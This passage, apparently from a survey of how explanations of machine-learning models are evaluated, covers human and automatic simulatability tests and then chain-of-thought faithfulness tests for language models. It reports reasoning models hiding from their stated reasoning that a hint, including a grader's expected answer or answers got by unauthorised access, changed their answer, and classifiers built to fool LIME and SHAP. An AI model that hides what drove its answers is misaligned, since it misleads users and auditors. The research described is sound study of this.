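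Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. One model judged film reviews and the other predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for incomes but by only 1.0 for reviews. Prototype, which shows the stored example that the model found most similar, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. None of the other changes was statistically significant, including those from combining all the explanations.

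These results are weak evidence in both directions. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may also have helped. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, add that every participant took the test without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gains. The Prototype result comes from a classifier designed to decide by similarity, so we can learn little from it about explaining an ordinary network.

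One test item shows how an explanation can fail. The model gave a positive prediction for "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and Anchors explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed, and the prediction became negative. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it did not help participants predict the output for the edited review.

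Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Asking people whether an explanation is good is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it. Other simulation studies have been just as discouraging. For example, according to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that heatmaps did not help people predict the outputs of a model that answers questions about pictures.

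### A trained student in place of a person

People can study only a few dozen examples, but a program can study thousands. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat the explained model as a teacher and train a second model, the student, to imitate it. The student sees explanations during training but not during the test. Its score is its simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs for which student $f_S$ and teacher $f_T$ agree:

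$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

A method is good if its explanations raise this accuracy above that of a student trained without them.

Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT, a language network, to classify film reviews and used it as the teacher. Each explanation highlighted 10% of a review's words. Some students learned to put their attention weights on the highlighted words, and others learned to predict the highlights as a second task. The researchers also tried a trivial code that reveals the prediction, like the one Jacovi and Goldberg described. It highlighted the first tenth of the review if the prediction was positive and the next tenth if it was negative.

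The table gives simulation accuracies, in per cent, for two of the students. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Highlights in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention weights | 93.9 | 78.1 |

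The trivial code made the BERT student much worse, so hiding the explanations during the test works as intended for that student. The LSTM student gained 4.7 points from random highlights and 6.3 from the trivial code, more than it gained from LIME. Those highlights contain no reasons, so the extra training task itself probably helped this student. With 8,000 reviews, most of the difference disappeared.

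The main objection to trained students is that the score reflects the student's ability as well as the explanation's content. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that a flexible student can find patterns in the training data that the explanation never supplied, and can make up for flaws in the explanation. Two methods can therefore swap places when the student changes. For example, when students predicted the highlights as a second task, DeepLIFT ranked joint last if the student was a smaller BERT, but first among the methods other than attention if it was a larger one.

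Such swaps were not typical. Across all pairs of students and training methods, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, and changing only the settings of one type of student hardly affected them. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several different students, which makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them but doesn't remove the effect of what the students have in common.

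### Recovering a prediction from its neighbours

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents AXE, which uses a much simpler predictor. For each input, it finds the $k$ inputs in the dataset that are closest on the $n$ features the explanation ranks highest, then takes a vote among the model's predictions for them. The score is the share of inputs for which the vote matches the model's own prediction.

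For example, suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If the explanation for the input (2, 2) names $x_1$, the neighbours have $x_1$ near 2. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the vote is right. If the explanation names $x_2$ instead, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, and the vote is no better than chance. Testing the model by changing $x_1$ slightly would show no effect, and changing it a lot would produce inputs outside the clusters.

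Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models manipulated to hide discrimination. These models decide about real people by race or sex alone, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that the explanation names a harmless feature. For all ten models, AXE scored explanations naming the protected feature higher than those naming the harmless one. Two scores based on altering inputs did so for seven and three of the models, respectively.

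This test was favourable to AXE because each model used a single feature on real data. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If postcode closely tracked race in the data, an explanation that named postcode could score almost as well as one that named race. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination would want to tell those explanations apart.

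### Adding up curves without fitting anything

Selbæk and Hammer remove the student altogether. They turn a method's explanations into a predictor by a fixed recipe for tabular data:

1. For each feature, draw a curve of how much each of its values raises or lowers the output, according to the explanations.
2. Shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training data.
3. For a new row, read off the curve of each feature and add the readings to the model's average output.
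4. Compare the results with the model's outputs on held-out rows.

If $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$ and $\bar f$ is the model's average output, the predictor and its score are

$$g(x) = \bar f + \sum_j c_j(x_j), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score.

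Two of the four methods Selbæk and Hammer compare produce curves directly. Partial dependence sets a feature to a given value in many rows, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. Accumulated local effects (ALE) divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, measures how the output changes across each one using only the rows that lie in it, and adds up the changes. SHAP produces separate attributions for each row, so they sort the rows into 20 bins by the feature's value, average the attributions in each bin, and connect the averages with straight lines. They treat LIME the same way, after multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean.

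The film-review classifier can illustrate such a predictor. The classifier's score is 0.8 if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, plus 0.1 if it contains "pleasant". If each word occurs in half of the reviews, independently of the others, the average score is 0.65. The partial dependence curves add 0.2 for "superb", 0.2 for "brilliant" and 0.05 for "pleasant" when the word is present, and subtract the same amount when it is absent.

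| Words in the review | Classifier's score | Sum of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| superb, brilliant, pleasant | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| superb, pleasant | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| brilliant, pleasant | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| pleasant | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every prediction is off by 0.2, including those for reviews without "pleasant", so the $R^2$ is about 0.67. No other set of curves would do better here, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent that the second strong word adds nothing. An explanation that conveys this interaction therefore scores no higher for doing so.

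### The comparison of four methods

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine quality and spam, and four types of model: random forests, gradient boosting, support vector machines and neural networks. They repeated everything on 20 random splits of the data. They also shuffled the values along each curve to check that the score depends on the explanations. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. The third column shows the results when each curve is rescaled by least squares.

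| Method | $R^2$, curves as they are | $R^2$, values shuffled | $R^2$, curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Every method scored below zero after shuffling, so the score clearly depends on the shape of the curves. The paper also uses damaged curves to test six metrics, including its own. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets, while ALE and partial dependence were too close to separate.

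Rescaling shrinks the gap between SHAP and LIME from 0.258 to 0.061. Most of LIME's deficit therefore came from scale, because its fitting method pulls the coefficients of its linear models towards zero. For someone who only wants to know which values push the output up or down, the first column overstates the disadvantage of using LIME.

SHAP's lead also depends on the data. On five artificial datasets with independent features, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that SHAP could not do better there, because when features are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive approximation of the model. SHAP's averages estimate the same curves less directly, so they can only add noise.

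Real features are rarely independent. If tall people in a dataset are also heavy, partial dependence still uses the model's outputs for people who are tall and very light, which can distort the curve. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, partial dependence curves reproduced the neural networks' outputs with an $R^2$ of only 0.54, compared with about 0.9 for the tree-based models. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that neural networks give more extreme outputs for unfamiliar combinations of features, but they did not test this.

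SHAP might also have benefited from the binning, which partial dependence does not need. As a control, the researchers binned the model's own outputs without any explanation. With rescaling, those curves averaged 0.781, below every method except LIME. So binning alone doesn't produce SHAP's score, but it could still improve SHAP's curves, since averaging over real rows picks up some of the dependence between features.

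Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting the model's output for a new row by averaging the summed SHAP attributions of its neighbours. Each SHAP explanation covers one row, and its attributions always add up to the model's output for that row minus the model's average output. If the average output is 0.5 and the output for a neighbour is 0.9, attributions of (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.6, 1.0) both sum to 0.4 and contribute the same amount to the prediction. The method therefore just averages the model's outputs for nearby rows, and a made-up explanation with the right total would score as well as a real one.

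The recipe fits only the average level, so it avoids the objection to trained students. However, it scores a method's average curves instead of the separate explanations that users see. Two rows with the same value of a feature can have very different SHAP attributions, and the binning averages out this difference. The recipe is also unsuited to photographs, where a curve for one pixel position means little because the object can be anywhere in the image.

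### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness to people

Three studies scored explanations automatically and also measured how much they helped people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. On ImageNet, participants' accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 76.1% with similar images. On photographs of dog breeds, no explanation improved on the confidence alone, and some lowered accuracy by about five points.

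Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on each image with three localisation scores, including the pointing game. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. They may be low for reasons other than bad metrics. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of explanation, so accuracy per image was very noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. The comparison also used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, where "accuracy" just means how often people said yes.

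Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, asked 62 people whether partly hidden faces in photographs were happy or angry. An explanation method chose which pixels to show, from 5% to 60% of the image. Participants were consistently most accurate with Guided Backprop, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. The researchers also gave the masked images to the classifier, but its accuracy produced no clear ranking of the methods.

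Three methods are too few to show that the two kinds of score are unrelated. The task also favours methods that draw recognisable outlines. Guided Backprop did badly in the parameter randomisation test, so people may have recognised a smile from an outline that had little to do with the classifier.

Colin and colleagues ran the study that comes closest to measuring simulatability. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without explanations. Each person saw only one kind of explanation or none, which avoids the practice effect in Hase and Bansal's design. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions made without using the model.

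In the first of three tasks, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it separated two plant families by their leaves, which untrained people find hard. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, averaged over the sessions.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
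|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people predict a model's outputs. After two sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM correctly predicted 85.7% of the model's outputs on the husky and wolf task, compared with 66.2% for people who saw no explanations. But no method helped on the fox task, and only SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant improvement on both of the other tasks.

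The researchers compared these figures with deletion scores. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and the methods that were least useful on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores. The comparison covers six methods and a single metric, whose rankings depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. It is good evidence against using deletion scores to choose explanations for people, but weaker evidence about faithfulness in general.

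For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps give the wrong kind of information. A heatmap can mark the ears of both species without showing whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Explanations helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this idea. The evidence is not conclusive, because the pattern comes largely from comparing three tasks that also differ in other ways.

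### Faithful, useful, or both

A common reply to these studies is that faithfulness and usefulness are different aims, so their scores need not agree. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful and no use to anyone. Selbæk and Hammer make the same point about their own score, which would reward a method that spread its information over forty features. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In the ImageNet study, one group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier. That group scored 72.1%, about the same as the Grad-CAM group's 72.6%.

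The reply works well for the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Biessmann and Refiano, whose participants judged labels and faces, because an explanation can help with those tasks without being faithful to the model. It works less well for the study by Colin and colleagues, whose participants had to predict the model's outputs. If a method's heatmaps are more faithful but don't help people predict those outputs, its users have gained little from the extra faithfulness.

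None of these studies has shown that the automatic versions of simulatability predict what people learn. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with 30 crowdworkers, who each studied 40 film reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output for 20 more. Accuracy was 69% with attention weights, 68% with LIME and 75% with random words, although attention weights had done best with the trained student models. With ten people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and they don't support using a student model's score to predict human performance.

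People can also predict a model's outputs correctly from an unfaithful explanation. Suppose every snowy photograph in the wolf dataset also contained pine trees, and a heatmap marked the trees instead of the snow. People would learn that trees mean "wolf" and would predict the model's outputs perfectly. Photographs of snow without trees would expose the mistake, which is a reason to include edited or unusual inputs in the test, as Hase and Bansal did with their counterfactuals.

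## Scoring explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary prose. It may write the explanation after answering, or it may first write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have had extra training to write long chains of thought.

A written explanation doesn't assign a number to each feature, so an evaluator can't rank the features and remove them in order. Fluent prose is also plausible whether or not it is faithful. A common automatic score counts the words an explanation shares with one written by a person. This score doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so it can't measure faithfulness. Such scores also aren't reliable measures of plausibility. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate ten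 question-answering systems whose explanations were sentences selected from Wikipedia. The ratings correlated poorly with how much those sentences overlapped with human-selected ones.

The tests below instead change the question or the reasoning and compare the model's behaviour with its text.

### Hint tests

A hint test gives the model a known reason to change its answer and checks whether the explanation reports it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. The usual procedure has four steps:

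1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model, the judge, decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of a question asking which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Mississippian", but it switches to "Hohokam" when the question begins with the remark that a Stanford professor favours that answer. The model passes the test if it reasons that Mississippian fits better but defers to the professor, and fails if it simply asserts that the Hohokam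 built the mounds.

With this hint, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor in 59% of the switched cases, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 68% and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview in 47%. The best model without reasoning training did so in 13%. These rates depended heavily on the hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, the three reasoning models acknowledged it in 17% to 35% of cases. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model named the question as its reason for switching.

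A 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and found lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated that design with 498 exam questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters in use explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement.

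He also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint and suppress it. This is thin evidence of suppression, because the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a reply can do that without mentioning a professor. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer.

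Some of the switches may be unrelated to the hint, because Chua and Evans found that models change their answers 1% to 5% of the time anyway. When an answer changes by chance, the model has no influence from the hint to report. Chance switches make up a larger share of the total when a hint rarely changes the answer. One of Young's hints told the model that it had chosen a particular option in an earlier conversation. The answer changed in only 650 of 5,976 runs with this hint, and models acknowledged it least often. Chance switches could explain some of the missing acknowledgments, but probably not most of them, since many chance switches would be to an option other than the hinted one.

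### What the judge counts as an acknowledgement

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For example, a model might write "the professor chose B, but let me check" and then argue for B without saying that the professor's opinion mattered. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three judges on the same 10,276 switched cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. A pipeline that passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, found one in 69.7%.

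The disagreement was concentrated in certain hints:

| Hint | Switched cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

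For the professor's opinion, the pipeline accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 2 that the pipeline rejected. Nearly all the explanations mentioned the professor, so the two judges disagreed almost entirely about whether the mention amounted to a reason. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the pipeline and seventh under Claude.

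Young does not say which judge is right, and no set of human labels settles the question. He recommends reporting results from several judges, which shows how uncertain a score is. An evaluator still has to decide whether to check that the text mentions the hint or that it presents the hint as a reason. The second is closer to what a reader wants from an explanation.

A judge can also be inaccurate. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared their judge, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, with their own annotations. The judge matched the annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements of the hint it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the texts acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched the annotations more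 often.

### Whether silence about a hint makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself. They argue that leaving out the hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. In their tests of three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, at least 80% of the switched cases failed the hint test for every model, dataset and hint.

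They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. If $n$ of the samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples acknowledges it is

$$\mathrm{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four samples acknowledges the hint, faithful@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at $k$ = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the black squares and metadata hints, more samples hardly raised the small models' scores.

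Zaman and Srivastava take the rise in faithful@$k$ as evidence of incompleteness. This is weak evidence, because faithful@$k$ cannot fall as $k$ grows. If every sample had the same chance of mentioning the professor, a 13% chance would be enough to produce a score of 0.9 at $k$ = 16. A user normally reads one explanation, which would then omit the professor about seven times in eight.

Their second argument is stronger. They measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. For each question,

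$$\mathrm{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \mathrm{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the probability of "Hohokam" is 0.1 for the plain question with its own reasoning. Adding the professor hint to the question but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Keeping the plain question but inserting the reasoning written under the hint raises it to 0.7, an indirect effect of 0.6. In this example, most of the hint's influence comes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions a professor. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. With metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the model took the answer from the metadata and the reasoning had less influence.

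A text that omits the hint may still be the argument that produced the answer, rather than a story made up afterwards. But a reader would not learn from it why the argument favoured the Hohokam. That may not matter to someone checking the steps of an argument, but the omission misleads an auditor who wants to know whether an improper influence decided a case. The hint test is appropriate for that purpose.

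### Editing the reasoning

Another group of tests asks only whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues proposed four edits in 2023. Suppose a model has to say whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. It writes that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, and answers "no". The evaluator can then:

- cut the text off after the monkey's lifespan and ask for the answer immediately;
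- change 80 years to 8 and let the model continue from there;
- replace the whole text with dots;
- reword the text without changing its meaning.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three edits should tend to change the answer, or at least its probability, and the rewording should not. If the model still answers "no" after reading that humans live 8 years, the written comparison did not determine the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that Claude models depended on their reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the same work as showing that models can reach the correct answer even when their reasoning stops early or contains errors.

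Zaman and Srivastava applied the dots to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and the share reached 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with black squares. In another test, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asked it for the answer without any reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested passed. This test is lenient because a chain needs only one influential step to pass, so longer chains have more chances.

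If editing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the cause is ambiguous. The model may have failed to use its reasoning, or it may not have needed any to answer that humans outlive monkeys. In the second case, the text could still correctly describe what the model relies on. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the text, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text reflects how the model decides. An explanation written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness, so editing tests don't apply to it.

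A changed answer is also ambiguous. Half a sentence or a row of dots is unusual input for a model, so the damage itself may have changed the answer, as it may when an evaluator paints pixels in a photograph grey.

### Counting mentions of words that matter

Hint tests count only the cases where the hint worked, so a model could pass them all by mentioning everything. A test by Atanasova and colleagues has the same flaw. It inserts a random word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation contains that word. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input as its explanation.

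Their Correlational Counterfactual Test also uses the insertions that had little effect. It measures the impact of each insertion by how far it moves the predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_{y}|P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each class $y$ before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this impact and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. In one example, Llama 2 70B had to predict whether a text about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" moved the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. Mentioning the inserted word raises the correlation when the word caused such a large shift and lowers it when the word changed nothing.

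The two tests give very different pictures of the same explanations. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers afterwards:

| Dataset | Prediction-changing words that the explanation omitted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

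ECQA has the fewest omissions and also the lowest correlation. Its explanations tend to repeat much of the question, so the mention of a word is almost no evidence that the word mattered.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, then found that the correlation has the opposite bias and favours short explanations. Most random words change nothing, and on ComVE only 1.4% of them changed the prediction of Qwen 2.5 72B. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inserted words change the prediction, and a model writes both a short and a long explanation each time:

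| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the 20 words that mattered | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
| Mentions of the 980 words that did not | 49 (5%) | 294 (30%) |
| Correlation between mattering and being mentioned | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The older test uses only the first row and scores the long explanations higher. The correlation is higher for the short ones, because harmless words are so common that mentioning 30% of them lowers the correlation more than the eight extra hits raise it.

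Their solution, F-AUROC, uses explanations of several lengths from the model. It plots the two percentages for each length against each other and computes the area under the outline of the points. An area of 0.5 means that mentions are uninformative, and 1 is perfect. Together, the two lengths above give about 0.85. The area doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are, and a model can't raise it just by writing more.

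Among 75 models from 13 families, larger models scored higher within each family. But the tests used everyday common-sense questions, where there is little reason to expect a model to hide anything. Checking whether an explanation mentions an inserted word is also crude. It can catch a clear omission. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", Qwen 2.5 72B moved from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment" on whether an old man was outdoors, and its explanation mentioned only that he was sweeping the ground. But the same check would have passed an explanation that used "greyish" in an irrelevant remark and failed one that used a synonym.

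*Walk the Talk?* (2025) evaluates explanations using concepts instead of single words. For each concept, it estimates how much changing the concept affects the model's answer and how often the explanations imply that the concept matters. It then scores how well the two estimates agree.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, score an explanation by how accurately people or another model can use it to predict the explained model's answers to related questions, a test called counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. A language model writes the related questions, and the evaluator compares the predicted answers with the explained model's actual answers, leaving out questions whose answers can't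 be inferred from the explanation. If answers to six of ten questions can be inferred and the model answers five of those six as predicted, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83.

GPT-4, for example, answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it was a poor guide to how GPT-4 would answer a similar question.

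Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, and reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision also did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate. A second score, generality, measures the variety of questions an explanation covers. It is needed because an explanation could get high precision by covering only near-copies of the original question.

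Chen and colleagues checked their score by forcing models to justify answers the models had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can detect very bad explanations. They also compared models' inferences with people's. On the general-knowledge questions, agreement corrected for chance was 0.504 between two people, 0.486 between GPT-4 and people, and only 0.339 between GPT-3 and people, so a weak model is a poor substitute for human readers.

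However, a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. A predictor that knows the original answer may guess that a similar question gets the same one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare the predictor's accuracy without and with the explanation, as Hase and Bansal did with people. They divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

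$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 87%, this normalised simulatability gain is 0.07/0.20, or 35%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from tables about subjects such as heart disease and income. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and both were real rows of the table, which avoids unnatural edits. With five models as predictors, every tested model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compares predictions with and without explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results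 as positive.

To test whether any sensible explanation of the answer would produce the gain, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Models' own explanations were better in all five families, which is evidence that they contain some information about the model that a model from another family lacks. But about nine tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it comes from a reasonable account of the case, which similar models would share.

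Some explanations also failed seriously, which the average does not show. For the ten models whose figures the paper lists, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, the model chose to swerve, which nobody could have predicted from the stated principle. On moral dilemmas of this kind, the average gain was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes cases.

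These results are compatible with those of the hint tests. A model can correctly describe how it weighs age and blood pressure and still leave out that a professor's opinion changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues criticise hint tests because the tests stop working once models stop following hints. The open models in Young's study still followed the hints in 20% to 45% of runs on average. But a hint test has no cases to score if a model ignores every hint, while a prediction test works as long as the model's answers vary with the input.

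### Consistency and the model's inner workings

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other without examining its internal computation. A model could give consistent answers and explanations even if it produces them through different processes.

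CC-SHAP computes SHAP attributions of the input words twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compares the two. If "mound" and "maize" get most of the credit for the answer "Mississippian" but the explanation depends mainly on "squash", the score is low even if the explanation sounds right. CC-SHAP gives a continuous score for each case and needs no edited inputs. But SHAP has the same weaknesses as other removal methods, and it shows which words influenced the explanation, not what the explanation says about them.

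The objection is stronger when someone reads a chain of thought as a record of the model's computation than when it is made against prediction tests. People use prediction tests to find out what the model will do, so they want explanations that are consistent with its behaviour.

### Testing the metrics on models with edited knowledge

Testing whether a metric can identify faithful explanations requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Random attributions can serve as the less faithful explanation, as in the test by Chan and colleagues, but random words would not pass for a written explanation.

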